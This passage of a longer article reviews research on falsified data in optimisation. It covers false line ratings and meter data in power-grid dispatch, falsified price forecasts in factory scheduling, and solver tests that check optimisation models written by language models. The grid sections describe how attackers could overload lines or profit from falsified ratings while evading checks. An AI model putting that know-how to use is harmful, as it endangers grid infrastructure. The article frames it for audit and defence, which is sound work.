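Raising the rating of B's line would have been enough, because B is cheaper. The 50 extra megawatts save 1,500, which is 50 times the true shadow price of 30 and the most that such a rise can save. This saving doesn't measure the harm, because an overloaded line can overheat, sag and disconnect.

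### Choosing the worst ratings

Shelar and colleagues describe the tampering as a game with two moves. The attacker first picks false ratings for some of the lines, each within a permitted range. The operator's program then finds the cheapest dispatch under those ratings. The attacker's score is the largest percentage by which the flow on any of these lines exceeds the line's true rating. To find the worst case, Shelar and colleagues replace the operator's problem with the conditions an optimal dispatch must satisfy, which turns the two problems into a single integer program.

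They solved it for the three-line example over 24 hours of changing demand, and for a standard test grid with 118 buses (points where lines, generators and customers connect). In both, the most damaging ratings were mostly at the top or bottom of their permitted ranges. A check that each rating is within its range would pass all of them, but ratings that stay at these extremes in ordinary weather would be suspicious.

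These results are worst cases. Basumallik (2020), in *A Taxonomy of Data Attacks in Power Systems*, notes that the attacker in this model knows the grid's layout, its generating costs and the power entering and leaving the grid at each bus. The model uses a linear approximation of power flow. Shelar and colleagues found that overloads could be smaller under the full equations, so an attacker who relied on the approximation might overestimate the damage.

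### What would reveal the overload

After the tampering, the operator sees a line carrying 200 megawatts with a rating of 200. The meters also read 200, as the dispatch program predicted, so comparing the plan with the measurements doesn't reveal the overload. Only comparing the flow with the true rating does. An auditor can make that comparison before the dispatch is carried out by calculating the flows from the proposed plan.

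Shelar and colleagues list possible defences, including checking the program's output and comparing it with the output of a second copy. The second copy helps only if its ratings come from a source the attacker couldn't reach.

*Variable Transmission Line Ratings* (Gentle, Alam and colleagues, 2024) explains that a US federal rule, Order No. 881, requires grid companies to keep a database of line ratings and the methods used to calculate them. If someone changes a rating only in the dispatch software, the database still holds the correct figure. But if someone falsifies the weather data used to calculate the rating, the database will hold the false rating too, and an auditor then has to repeat the calculation with weather data from another source.

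A false air temperature must be implausibly low to raise a line's rating by much. Roughly, a line's heating rises with the square of the current, and its cooling rises in proportion to how much hotter it is than the air. Suppose B's line may run at up to 75°C on a 35°C day, a difference of 40 degrees. To carry a third more current, it would need a difference of about 71 degrees, so the false air temperature would have to be 4°C. Wind is harder to check because it varies along the line, and Gentle and colleagues say that a line's capacity is most sensitive to wind speed and direction.

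The line's protective relay, which disconnects the line when the current is too high, sets another limit on the false rating. *Transmission Line Rating Attack in Two-Settlement Electricity Markets* (Ye, Ge and colleagues) assumes that an attacker who can't alter the relay will keep the false rating below the level at which the relay trips. Otherwise the line might disconnect and expose the attack.

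Some lines also have sensors that measure the conductor's temperature, tension or sag. These can show that a line is too hot even if every rating in the control centre is wrong. The warning may come in time, because lines heat up gradually. Operators use emergency ratings that allow a line to carry more than its normal rating for 15 to 30 minutes or for two to four hours.

### Ratings that change every hour

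A changed rating used to be easier to notice because traditional ratings, which rest on cautious assumptions about the weather, change only with the seasons. Order No. 881 requires ratings that follow the air temperature and are updated at least hourly, with a deadline of July 2025 for companies without an extension. According to Gentle and colleagues, these ratings are up to 15 per cent higher on average than the traditional ones. Dynamic ratings, which also account for wind and other local conditions, can be higher still. On three lines in Pennsylvania, they were about 17 per cent above the temperature-based ratings.

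A false increase of 15 per cent in a line's rating could look like the effect of a change in the weather. Untampered ratings can also be wrong. On a cold, still night, a rating that adjusts for temperature but assumes a steady wind may overstate what the line can carry. If a sensor detects an overheated conductor on such a night, the cause may be the wind assumption rather than an attack.

Gentle and colleagues mention that someone could cause an overload by making a temperature sensor read too low, but they consider the added cybersecurity risk generally low and possible to mitigate. They suggest combining several weather sources to avoid spurious inputs. That seems a good precaution, since it also catches broken sensors.

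### When the measurements are false

Most research on tampering with dispatch concerns false data injection, in which an attacker falsifies measurements from the grid rather than the line ratings. Operators collect more readings than they need. A program called a state estimator finds the state of the grid that best fits them and rejects readings that don't fit. Suppose B produces 300 megawatts and its line to A carries 100. If the meter on its line to the city reads 150, 50 megawatts are missing, so the reading must be wrong.

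An attacker who can change enough readings can avoid detection. If the true state is x, the meters should read h(x) plus noise. The attacker replaces the readings with those for another possible state, h(x + c), keeping the same noise. The false readings agree with each other as well as the true ones did, so the estimator accepts them. *Impact of Solar Integration on Grid Security* (2025) extends this kind of attack to false figures for solar generation, again keeping the data physically consistent.

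False readings can have the same effect on the dispatch program as a false rating. If they understate the flow on B's line by 20 megawatts, the program limits the true flow minus 20 to at most 150, which is the same as limiting the true flow to at most 170.

The two attacks need different audits, however. Comparing measured flows with a trusted list of ratings will reveal a false rating, but not false measurements, because the flows themselves are then wrong. Measurements are therefore an independent audit only if the attacker can't alter them. In *Time-Stepped Cyber-Physical Simulation of DoS, DoD, and FDI Attacks*, Tossa, Madrigal and colleagues (2026) simulated a day on a 14-bus grid and found that false data caused significant differences between the true voltages and those the operator perceived.

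False loads can also make the dispatch program infeasible, which raising a rating can't do. *Modeling Load Redistribution Attacks in Integrated Electricity-Gas Systems* (2023) gives an example with two buses joined by a line that can carry 2 megawatts. The generator at the first bus must produce at least 5 megawatts and the load there is 3.5, so the line must carry at least 1.5. If false data lower the apparent load to 2.5, the line would have to carry at least 2.5, which exceeds its limit, so no dispatch is feasible.

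An infeasibility check catches falsified ratings that leave no feasible dispatch, but the operator's response can be expensive. In the example, the operator has to shut down the generator, which costs more than the worst attack found by the two-level model. That model had ignored attacks that leave no feasible dispatch.

### Planning for the loss of any one component

*Evaluating Power System Vulnerability to False Data Injection Attacks via Scalable Optimization* (2016) describes earlier work in which false measurements overloaded lines on a 24-bus test grid. The dispatch program in that work modelled the grid only as it stood, not after a failure. Real operators usually require N − 1 reliability, which means the grid must stay within its limits if any one line or generator fails.

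Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks*, tested how much this requirement helps on a synthetic grid modelled on Texas, with 2,000 buses, 3,210 branches (lines and transformers) and 432 generators. Even at peak demand, the most heavily loaded branch carried 76.72 per cent of its limit. They first designed attacks for the simple dispatch program. The attacker's calculations predicted an overload on this branch, but the actual flow didn't change. The branch already had spare capacity, so false data that made it appear to have more did not lead the program to send more power through it.

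Chu and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of the operator's programs and tried again with 25 branches that would be close to their emergency limits after a single failure. The attacks could overload eight of them, mostly by less than 10 per cent, but only if a particular other component failed first. In normal operation, they couldn't overload any of the five most heavily loaded branches, even when the attacker could change apparent loads by 90 per cent.

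The attacker also needed access to many meters, and one attack required control of measurements at more than 800 buses. Chu and colleagues conclude that physical damage would be extremely hard to cause this way, but that the attack can still leave the grid less secure than it appears. In one case, the operator's analysis showed no overload after any single failure, but one failure would actually have pushed a line to 112.2 per cent of its emergency limit.

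### Would it also protect against false ratings?

Chu and colleagues falsified measurements but left the ratings correct. A simple example shows why some of the protection they found should also apply to false ratings. Two identical lines carry power to a city that would buy as much cheap power as the lines can deliver. Each line has a normal rating of 100 and an emergency rating of 115, the same ratio as in the Texas study. If one line fails, the other must carry everything, so the operator can send only 115 in total.

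| Normal and emergency ratings in the program | Total sent | Flow on each line | Flow on one line if the other fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 115 (true) | 115 | 57.5 | 115 |
| 120 and 115 | 115 | 57.5 | 115 |
| 120 and 138 | 138 | 69 | 138 |

Raising only the normal rating does not change the plan, because the emergency rating limits the flow. Raising both ratings by 20 per cent increases the flow, but each line still carries well under 100 until the other fails. To overload the lines in normal operation, an attacker would have to overstate the emergency rating by at least 74 per cent. Without the N − 1 requirement, raising the normal rating by 20 per cent would immediately overload both lines by 20 per cent.

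An attacker who falsifies a line rating doesn't have to tamper with many meters. They change one number, or two with the emergency rating, and the new values don't have to agree with measurements elsewhere. Both ratings may come from the same weather data, so one false temperature could raise them together. The attack is therefore easier than in the Texas study, although the N − 1 requirement still makes immediate harm less likely.

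The factory could adopt a similar rule. Suppose its 100 hours come from five workers with 20 hours each, and the manager wants a plan that four of them could complete. The labour limit becomes 80 hours, and the best plan is 80 units of the second product, worth 2,400. If someone falsely enters each worker's shift as 21 hours, the limit rises to 84, and the solver returns 4 units of the first product and 76 of the second. That plan needs 84 hours, so all five workers could complete it but four could not.

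This protection costs 200 a week, and it doesn't help if someone reweights the objective, because spare capacity protects only against plans that need too much of a resource. With the first product's weight at 61, the solver returns a plan with 40 units of that product and none of the second. The plan is worth 1,600, so the regret is 800, twice what it would be without the rule.

An attacker can also change the rule. Basumallik describes an attack that falsifies loads so that the dispatch no longer meets the N − 1 requirement. Every line stays within its limit until one fails, and several others may then disconnect. Measured flows would look normal before the failure. An auditor would have to repeat the analysis of possible failures with trusted loads and ratings.

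### Ratings that are too low

Lowering a rating shrinks the set of feasible plans and can make the program infeasible. In the city's case, the ratings of the two lines must add up to at least 300, so ratings of 100 and 190 would leave no feasible dispatch. If a feasible plan remains, it also satisfies the true limits and will pass an audit of the constraints. The harm, as with a reweighted objective, is a worse value on the true objective.

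Ye and colleagues studied how a trader could profit from falsified line ratings. The trader commits to buy or sell power at the day-ahead price and reverses each deal at the real-time price. A false rating can change local electricity prices because they depend on the shadow prices of the lines. In a 14-bus test grid, lowering one line's rating by just under 3 megawatts, or 15 per cent, raised the price at one bus from $41.05 to $77.30 and cut the price at another from $39.69 to $8.00. The trader's profit rose from $231.87 to $2,146.90. Lowering two ratings raised the profit to $5,804.10 and cut the price at one bus to minus $67.

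With those two lines protected, the largest profit was $366.09, even when the attacker could alter up to four of the others. It may therefore be worth finding the few ratings that matter most and checking those first. In this example, prices are also a better warning sign than flows, though real electricity prices can jump for ordinary reasons.

A lowered limit may also have no effect at first. In *Network Cascade Vulnerability Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization*, Lam, Anitescu and Subramanyam (2023) studied tampering that lowers the limits of the relays that disconnect overloaded lines, but never below the current flow on each line. The existing dispatch remains feasible and optimal, so nothing changes until a disturbance increases the flow somewhere.

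The size of a change to the line limits was a poor guide to the damage in simulations of a 30-bus grid with 41 lines. Each choice of limits was tested in about 200 simulations, each starting with the failure of two random lines. With the correct limits, an average of 12.3 lines failed. Lowering every limit to the current flow raised the average to 19.0, but the worst choice found lowered the limits by less and caused 23.0 failures. Another choice caused 22.3 with about a third as much tightening.

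The factory's missing cap also had no effect until a run with 140 hours of labour exposed it. The grid operator could read the settings back from the relays and either compare them with a separate record or use them in simulations of line failures.

### Work since 2025

Recent studies still describe much the same attack on ratings. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) lists line ratings among the data that an attacker can alter to change which dispatches the solver treats as feasible. It also notes that lowering a rating creates false congestion and forces the operator to use more expensive generators.

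The larger change is in how operators obtain the ratings. In *Dynamic Line Ratings in AC Optimal Power Flow*, Rabecq and Lee (2025) study dispatch with ratings that respond to real-time weather, and assume that the necessary data are available. In *Cybersecurity Considerations for Dynamic Line Rating Deployment*, Gentle, Priest and colleagues (2024) include arrangements in which a firm outside the grid company owns and runs the rating software in the cloud. When ratings change with the weather, a trusted copy of last season's ratings is only a rough guide for checking this hour's.

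A forecast could give operators a more current value to compare with a line's rating. Moradzadeh, Mouhammadpourfard and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Dynamic Line Rating Forecasting under Cyber-Attacks via Incremental Learning Frameworks*, report accurate forecasts of dynamic ratings even under attack. An operator could investigate any rating far above its forecast, although an attacker could keep a false rating within the forecast's normal error.

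Nobody appears to have repeated the Texas study with false ratings instead of false measurements. Such a test would need to change the normal and emergency ratings together, because changing only the normal ones would probably make the grid look safer than it is.

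## Factory schedules with falsified electricity prices

A factory that can choose when to use electricity saves money by using more of it when prices are low, a practice called demand response. In the program that schedules its production, the hourly prices are the weights in the objective, so falsifying them reweights the objective. Kortmann and Cramer measured the cost of such falsification.

### From forecast to schedule

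The factory has to plan before it knows the prices, so it relies on a forecast. Kortmann and Cramer trained a neural network on prices from the German day-ahead market, where companies trade electricity for each hour of the next day. They used data for 2023 and 2024 and kept November 2024 for testing. The network takes forecasts of demand, wind power and solar power, together with the previous day's prices, and predicts all 24 prices at once. A scheduling program then finds the cheapest plan at the predicted prices. Kortmann and Cramer calculated what each plan would have cost at the true prices.

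The attacker in the study alters the network's inputs and knows the network in full, which a real attacker seldom would. Each input can change by at most a set amount, where a size of 1 is about one standard deviation. One kind of manipulation pushes the predicted prices away from the original forecast, which tends to raise or lower them for the whole day. The other reverses the day's price pattern, so that expensive hours look cheap and vice versa.

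The scheduling model is a linear program that can represent many kinds of plant. It limits the plant's power use, how quickly that use can change and how much product the plant can store. The plant must make the same amount every day, whatever the prices. Kortmann and Cramer varied the plant's flexibility by giving it between 5 and 50 per cent more capacity than steady production needs. Without tampering, flexible scheduling cut the electricity bill by 3.2 per cent in the least flexible plant and 8.3 per cent in the most flexible, compared with running at a constant rate.

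### What the false prices cost

Kortmann and Cramer also set up the model to resemble four electrolysis processes, which use large amounts of electricity to refine metals or split compounds. The table gives their results for November 2024 in euros. The losses are those the reversal caused at three sizes of perturbation.

| Process | Bill at a constant rate | Saving from flexible schedule | Loss at 0.05 | Loss at 0.1 | Loss at 0.5 |
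|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 1,233,000 | 81,000 | 1,200 | 2,900 | 60,400 |
| Chlorine | 193,000 | 9,000 | 100 | 600 | 8,000 |
| Aluminium | 7,412,000 | 305,000 | 3,500 | 16,800 | 401,500 |
| Hydrogen | 8,235,000 | 896,000 | 10,100 | 40,900 | 785,500 |

A perturbation of size 0.1 reduces the four plants' savings by between 3.6 and 6.7 per cent. Kortmann and Cramer treat this as the largest perturbation that a person might overlook, and conclude that flexible scheduling then keeps about 90 per cent of its financial advantage. At 0.5, running the aluminium plant at a constant rate would have cost less than scheduling it by the forecast.

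Kortmann and Cramer chose the threshold of 0.1 by eye, from plots of the altered inputs. They didn't test whether plant operators would notice the changes, so the 90 per cent depends on an assumption about what people overlook. They also expect that a manipulation designed more carefully than their reversal could cause larger losses.

The losses grow much faster than the perturbations. Doubling the perturbation size from 0.05 to 0.1 multiplies the hydrogen plant's loss by four, and a further fivefold increase multiplies it by 19. This is probably because a small perturbation reorders only hours with similar prices, so choosing the wrong hour adds little to the cost, while a large one can make the most expensive hours look like the cheapest.

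More flexible plants lost more money in absolute terms, but for sizes up to about 0.25, the share of savings lost was nearly the same at every level of flexibility. The season mattered more. In summer, solar power creates such a strong daily pattern that the most flexible plant kept some savings even at 0.5, but in winter its savings fell to around zero. The November results therefore probably overstate the losses over a whole year.

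The hydrogen plant can shut down completely, so scheduling it is an integer program. The largest reversal changed more than 10 per cent of its yes-or-no decisions, but Kortmann and Cramer found no sign that these decisions made the plant more vulnerable. This fits the three-project example, where changing a weight, unlike changing the budget, altered each plan's value only gradually.

### Why the larger error did less harm

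The shift produced price forecast errors two to three times as large as those from the reversal, but it cost the plants much less. At the largest size, every version of the general plant kept more than 70 per cent of its savings under the shift, while the reversal eliminated the savings of the most flexible versions.

For example, a plant might have to use 8 megawatt-hours over four hours, with between 1 and 3 in each hour. The true prices are 40, 60, 100 and 80 euros per megawatt-hour. Running at a constant rate would cost 560 euros.

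| Prices in the program | Average error | Use in each hour | Reported cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 60, 100, 80 (true) | 0 | 3, 3, 1, 1 | 480 | 480 |
| 90, 110, 150, 130 (shifted) | 50 | 3, 3, 1, 1 | 880 | 480 |
| 100, 80, 40, 60 (reversed) | 40 | 1, 1, 3, 3 | 480 | 640 |

The shifted prices make the reported cost absurd but do not change the plan. The reversed prices have a smaller average error and the correct daily average, and the reported cost is exactly what the manager would expect, but the resulting plan costs a third more than it should.

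Kortmann and Cramer attribute the difference to how far the weights can change before an optimal plan stops being optimal. To test this, they measured what share of the variables that define the optimal corner changed. At the largest size, about 45 per cent changed for the most flexible plant and 5 per cent for the least flexible. The reversal changed more of these variables than the shift did.

They also liken the shift to multiplying every price by the same factor, which never changes the best plan, but the comparison isn't quite right because adding 50 to every price changes the ratios between them. The shift doesn't change the best plan because the plant uses 8 megawatt-hours under any plan, so the extra 50 adds 400 to the cost of each. Mukherjee and Panda (2026), in *Forecast Projection and Decision Regret*, prove this result for any flexible consumer that must buy a fixed amount of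 energy.

A shift can do damage when the total is not fixed. If someone subtracted 25 from both products' earnings in the two-product factory, the weights would become 15 and 5. The first weight would then be three times the second, and the solver would switch to the plan of 40 and 20, with a regret of 400.

### Evidence from batteries

Falsified prices can do more financial damage with batteries than with factories, because a battery misled about an expensive hour buys at a high price and may then sell at a low one. *Adversarial Data in Demand Side Management*, a conference abstract on the same kind of attack, reports considerable financial losses, particularly for grid-scale storage.

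Le Roux-Tardif (2026), in *Price Information Is Not Enough*, used 939 days of French day-ahead data to test the effects of price order and price size separately. With perfect knowledge of prices, a battery that could run for two hours at full power earned €61,100 per megawatt a year. Le Roux-Tardif then gave the scheduling program the correct order of the hours but arbitrary prices, on the same scale from 0 to 100 every day. The battery still earned €59,700. When the program instead received exact prices, but with each day's highest and lowest swapped, earnings fell 53 per cent to €28,600. A four-hour battery lost about 31 per cent, because it trades in more hours and depends less on any two of them.

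On a day with hourly prices, swapping those two numbers reverses the order of 45 of the 276 pairs of hours. Falezza (2026), in *When Forecast Accuracy Fails*, simulated a battery trading on the German market during the day to find what share of pairs a forecast needs to order correctly. Forecasts that ordered at least about 93 per cent correctly captured 97 per cent or more of the possible revenue. The required share rose to between 97.5 and 99.5 per cent when the simulated forecasts kept the full spread of real prices.

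Falezza's comparison of four actual forecasting methods is weaker evidence, because the methods with better ordering also had smaller average errors. Studies of real forecasts have had mixed results. *Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025) found no apparent correlation between better accuracy and better trading results on one European exchange, but a more visible one in two other markets.

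The gaps between prices matter as well as their order. A battery loses some energy and wears slightly in each cycle, so a trade is profitable only if the gap between the two prices is large enough. A forecast with the right order but the wrong gaps can therefore lead to too much or too little trading.

### When someone alters the prices directly

An attacker who goes through a forecaster can move the prices only as far as the forecaster responds. The altered weather data must also look physically possible, so Kortmann and Cramer removed negative wind power and night-time solar power. Neither limit applies if a language model copies prices from a document into an optimisation model, so the 90 per cent figure does not show how much of the savings would remain after such an attack. Le Roux-Tardif's exchange of two prices is a closer parallel, although it concerns batteries and nobody carried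 it out as an attack on text.

The finding about direction generalises better, because it depends on the scheduling program and not on how the false prices got into it. It also affects what a checker should look for, since a manager who compares the day's average price with last week's would question the shifted prices in the example but accept the reversed ones.

The reported cost would not reveal the reversal either. *NLData2Opt* (2026), a benchmark in which language models derive or predict the numbers for an optimisation model from text and data, notes that errors of meaning pass compilation and show up as discrepancies in the final objective value. In the example, both costs are 480, so there is no discrepancy. The reversed prices are the true ones in a different order, and with these limits any reordering gives the same reported cost.

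An honest mistake can have the same effect. Li and colleagues include misaligned time indices in their list of objective errors. If the four prices slip by one hour and the last moves to the front, the program reads 80, 40, 60 and 100. The plan becomes 1, 3, 3 and 1, which costs 600 at the true prices. The four values are right but assigned to the wrong hours, so a checker must compare each hour's price with the price list for that hour.

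Checking the model's prices against their source is easy if the factory buys at a published tariff or already has the market's results. However, according to Nord Pool's *SDAC 15-minute MTU go-live*, the European day-ahead auction has offered 15-minute products since the delivery day of 1 October 2025, which can mean 96 prices a day instead of 24. It is better not to let a language model copy the prices at all. *From Natural Language to Solver-Ready Power System Optimization* (2025) describes a system in which the language model writes objective terms with explicit links to the data. If a term links to the price table, a reviewer only needs to check that the link points to the right table and hours, and that the table is correct.

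Automatic corrections need care. Suppose the market has a price cap of 100, and software lowers any higher price to the cap before scheduling. The shifted prices become 90, 100, 100 and 100. Their average error falls from 50 to 27.5, but the last three hours now have the same price. The solver may therefore schedule heavy production in the third hour, which is actually the most expensive of the day. The plan then costs 560, no less than running at a constant rate. Mukherjee and Panda studied this effect in battery trading on the Indian market, where lowering forecasts to the cap can remove the price differences that make a trade worthwhile. When a price exceeds the cap, it is better to stop and find out where it came from.

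### Checking the plan once the true prices are known

When a plan uses forecast prices, they can be checked against actual prices only after the market has set them. On the European day-ahead market the wait is short. According to the fallback manual of SDAC (2025), the joint auction that couples most of the continent's markets, order books close at noon, preliminary results appear at 12:55 at the earliest, and final results appear at about 13:05 on a normal day. Delivery starts at midnight.

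A factory that pays the day-ahead price for whatever power it uses can solve the model again with the true prices in the afternoon, before the false prices have cost it anything. If it had to bid for fixed amounts by noon, however, it has already bought power for the wrong hours. It can still trade on the intraday market, which according to Falezza closes 30 minutes before delivery in Germany, but prices there may be worse.

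An audit in hindsight calculates the plan's regret, which is its cost at the true prices minus the cost of the best plan at those prices. Regret is easy to calculate but harder to interpret, because honest forecasts are also wrong. If a poor wind forecast had put the price in the second hour of the example at 85 instead of 60, the plan would have cost 520, a regret of 40 with no attacker involved. Mukherjee and Panda split the average regret into a part that no forecast could have avoided with the information available at the time and a part that comes from the forecasting method. An auditor who knows only the true prices cannot separate these two parts from each other or from any loss caused by tampering.

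Ordinary forecasting errors can be large enough to make a schedule earn less than one based on average prices. Le Roux-Tardif's battery earned €47,500 per megawatt a year when its schedule used only the average price for each month and hour. It earned only about €31,000 when its schedule used the true prices plus random errors of about €40 per megawatt-hour and treated the result as exact. If a schedule repeatedly earns less than one based on averages, that is a good reason to investigate, but a bad forecaster is a more likely cause than an attacker.

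Such errors would hide a small manipulation. At a size of 0.1, the hydrogen plant loses about €1,400 a day from savings of about €30,000. To isolate that loss, the auditor needs a separately held copy of the forecaster's inputs. Rerunning the forecast and the schedule from that copy gives the plan the factory would have followed, and pricing both plans at the true prices shows what the alteration cost. This is essentially how Kortmann and Cramer obtained their figures. If the copy differs from the inputs the forecaster used, the auditor has found the tampering before calculating any loss.

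Scoring the forecast instead of the plan can mislead, since the average error is larger for the harmless shift than for the damaging reversal. Le Roux-Tardif suggests a score that counts the pairs of hours whose prices are in the right order, weighting each pair by the true price difference. In the example, the shifted prices get a perfect score of 1 and the reversed prices get −1. Le Roux-Tardif offers the score only as a diagnostic to report alongside actual revenue.

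### Where hindsight is not available

An electricity market publishes a price for every hour, including hours in which the factory used hardly any power, so the auditor can work out what a different plan would have cost. For many other weights, a company learns the true value only for things it does. In the two-product factory, a false weight of 29 on the first product led to a plan that made none of it. The sales ledger then contains no sales of that product and can't be used to check the 29. To check it, the factory would have to get a quote from a customer or make a few units as a test.

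For weights that express a judgement, such as the penalty for a late order, no true value ever arrives.

A factory that plans every day can lose a few days' savings before an audit finds the problem, but it can then correct the next plan. A company that used false cost forecasts to decide where to build a depot may learn the true costs only after the depot is open.

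## Thousands of altered models put to solver-based tests

Even when no true values will become available, a checker can test a model by changing its numbers, solving it again and seeing how the optimum changes. Researchers have tried such tests on thousands of models with known errors.

Lian and colleagues built ReLoop around a test of this kind. On their retail-planning problems, the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 had the widest gap between the share of its programs that ran (91.1 per cent) and the share that were correct (0.5 per cent). Claude Opus 4.6 wrote fewer programs that ran (72.1 per cent) but far more that were correct (22.6 per cent). The researchers generally counted a program as correct if its optimal value was within 0.01 per cent of the reference. A faulty optimisation model can have the right optimal value, so the true shares of correct programs may be lower.

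ReLoop makes the language model work through the problem in stages, repairs programs that crash or are infeasible, and then runs its solver test. With all these steps, every program that Claude wrote for the 190 problems ran, but only 31.1 per cent were correct. Newer models would probably do better.

### Pushing a number to an extreme

ReLoop tests for a missing constraint by dividing a capacity by 1,000, as in the test of the factory's cap, or multiplying a demand by 100. It tests for missing objective terms by dividing costs by 1,000 and multiplying revenues by 100. If the optimal value changes by less than 5 per cent, ReLoop sends the program back for repair.

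Dividing the factory's labour limit by 1,000 reduces it to 0.1 hours and lowers the optimal value from 2,600 to 3. If the labour constraint is missing, the value stays at 2,800, so the test detects the removal. But a program with a labour limit of 105 hours passes, because its value also falls almost to zero. A program that gives the first product a weight of 61 also passes, because multiplying that weight by 100 greatly raises the value. Lian and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not cover coefficients of the wrong size.

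Detecting a missing constraint doesn't guarantee a repair. To stop bad repairs from spoiling good programs, ReLoop undoes any repair that shifts the optimal value by more than 4 per cent, which also blocks correct repairs that have a large effect on the plan. For example, restoring the factory's labour constraint lowers the value from 2,800 to 2,600, a shift of 7.1 per cent, so ReLoop would undo it. The user would still get a warning, but the program would remain wrong.

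The solver test raised Claude's share of correct programs from 75.4 to 79.8 per cent on 203 problems with shorter descriptions and mostly separate constraints. It corrected 11 programs and broke two. The share didn't change on the retail problems. Lian and colleagues explain that most of the remaining incorrect retail programs had the wrong overall structure but still responded plausibly when the numbers changed.

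### Why a threshold causes false alarms

Suppose the factory also has a warehouse with room for 100,000 units. Dividing that limit by 1,000 leaves room for 100, which is still more than the 80 units the factory makes. The optimal value doesn't change, so the test wrongly reports the warehouse constraint as missing.

*Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, by Haifeng Li and Mo Hai, proves that every threshold above zero has this problem, because some correct models respond by less than that percentage. A threshold of zero never flags anything. Li and Hai also ran their own version of ReLoop's test, without the repair steps, on 326 correct models, and it flagged 54.9 per cent of them.

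False alarms this common make results worse if software acts on them. In another experiment, a small language model wrote eight programs for each of 644 simple problems, and Li and Hai took the most common optimal value as the answer. This answer was right for 43.6 per cent of the problems. When they discarded the programs that failed the threshold test before the vote, the figure fell to 29.8 per cent, because the test had removed too many correct programs.

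A separate group's results also cast doubt on ReLoop's extreme-value test. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ORSMT*, asked language models for a mathematical formulation and the code to solve it, then checked whether the two matched. Their checker either proves that the formulation and the code are equivalent or finds a difference, such as a plan that only one of them allows. ReLoop's test gave a result for only 803 of 18,204 outputs. Among these, it flagged 324 of the 375 mismatched pairs (86 per cent) and 369 matching pairs (at least 86 per cent of the matching pairs), so a flag did not indicate whether the code matched the mathematics. Some flags on matching pairs may still have been right, because a formulation and its code can both lack the same constraint.

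### Tests that no correct model can fail

Li and Hai wanted tests that would never flag a correct model. They started from each number's role in the description. In the factory example, the 100 hours of labour are a capacity, the 40 that the first product earns is a reward, and the two hours it needs are a rate. A number can also be a requirement, a cost or a share of a total. Its role determines how the optimum can change when the number changes.

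| Test | Change to the factory | What a correct model must do | Result for the true model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Raise labour from 100 to 110 hours | Earn at least as much as before | 2,600 rises to 2,700 |
| Curvature | Solve with 60, 80 and 100 hours | Earn at least the average of the outer values at 80 hours | 2,400, against an average of 2,200 |
| Pricing out | Make the first product need a million hours per unit | Earn what it would if the product were banned | 2,400 both ways, to the nearest unit |
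| Zero resource | Set labour to 0 | Have no feasible plan, if the true model has none | Test doesn't apply |
| Swap | Exchange the two products' numbers | Keep the same optimal value | Test doesn't apply |

The curvature test relies on the same averaging argument that bounds the gain from raising a labour limit, so Li and Hai let variables take fractional values when they run the test on integer programs.

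The zero-resource test replaces ReLoop's threshold with a proof. Li and Hai first set the resource to zero in a trusted formulation. If that leaves no feasible plan, a correct model can't have one either, and a model that still returns a plan is certainly wrong. They call the solver's finding of infeasibility a certificate. (This is not the same as a dual certificate.)

No such certificate exists for the factory's labour. With zero hours the factory can't make anything, but making nothing satisfies every constraint, so the true model returns a feasible plan worth 0. If the factory had promised customers at least 50 units, it couldn't keep that promise with zero labour, and the certificate would exist. A program without the labour constraint would then fail the test because it would still return its usual plan of 40 and 40.

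A factory with no labour should earn nothing, but the program with the missing constraint would still return 2,800. Li and Hai's similar test covers only problems that minimise cost, where removing every requirement should bring the cost to zero. A version for problems that maximise profit would be useful when every product needs the resource that is set to zero.

The model with the missing labour constraint fails the pricing-out test. Without the constraint, the first product's labour hours have no effect, so raising them to a million leaves the value at 2,800, but banning the product lowers it to 2,400. A correct model would give the same value both ways.

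The swap test applies only to items that have the same role in a model. The factory's products have different roles because only the first has a cap. If neither had one, swapping their earnings and hours would be the same as swapping their names, and the optimal value would have to stay at 2,600.

Li and Hai prove that a correct model passes all these tests if the roles are right and the arithmetic is exact, so a model that fails any of them under those conditions is wrong. A model that passes them all may still be wrong. For the typical word problem in their study, the full set took only about 25 solver runs and 0.014 seconds.

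They add a few checks that need no roles, such as confirming that tripling every weight triples the optimal value. The properties these checks test hold for any linear or integer program, even a tampered one, so the checks can expose faulty software but not a wrong formulation.

### Detection rates for 6,947 mutants

The 326 correct models come from the official formulations in NL4OPT, a public set of word problems. Li and Hai made 6,947 mutants, each a copy of one of these models with a single error added. They used 11 types of error and made up to three versions of each type per model.

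Li and Hai ran the tests in two settings. In the first, the tests could use a complete trusted formulation. In the second, the roles of the numbers had to come from the altered model, so Li and Hai left out the zero-resource test, which needs a trusted formulation. The table gives the percentage of mutants that the tests flagged in each setting, and the percentage that the threshold test flagged.

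| Error | Mutants | With trusted formulation | Without it | Threshold test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint omitted | 846 | 42.9 | 0.0 | 86.8 |
| Inequality reversed | 849 | 73.3 | 49.6 | 63.6 |
| Two limits swapped | 693 | 41.4 | 16.5 | 62.9 |
| Objective term dropped | 647 | 44.2 | 19.9 | 89.8 |
| Maximise and minimise confused | 326 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 56.4 |
| Two items' rates swapped | 720 | 27.1 | 26.8 | 78.5 |
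| Limit fixed, ignoring the input data | 709 | 60.8 | 37.5 | 91.3 |
| Coefficient fixed, ignoring the input data | 755 | 38.8 | 38.8 | 94.8 |
| One number multiplied by ten | 750 | 38.8 | 38.5 | 78.4 |
| Whole objective doubled | 326 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 54.9 |
| Redundant constraint added | 326 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 54.9 |

Li and Hai's tests flagged none of the 326 correct models in either setting. With the trusted formulation, the tests detected 44.5 per cent of all the mutants, compared with 29.2 per cent without it.

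The threshold test flagged more mutants of most types, but many of those flags were unrelated to the error. It flagged 54.9 per cent of the correct models, and the same percentage of models with a doubled objective or a redundant constraint. It flagged omitted constraints at a rate about 32 percentage points higher than correct models. The same difference for Li and Hai's tests is 42.9 points with access to the trusted formulation and zero without it.

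### Why omitted constraints go undetected

With the trusted formulation, 270 of the 846 omitted constraints had a certificate, and the tests caught all of them. The tests caught only about 16 per cent of the other 576.

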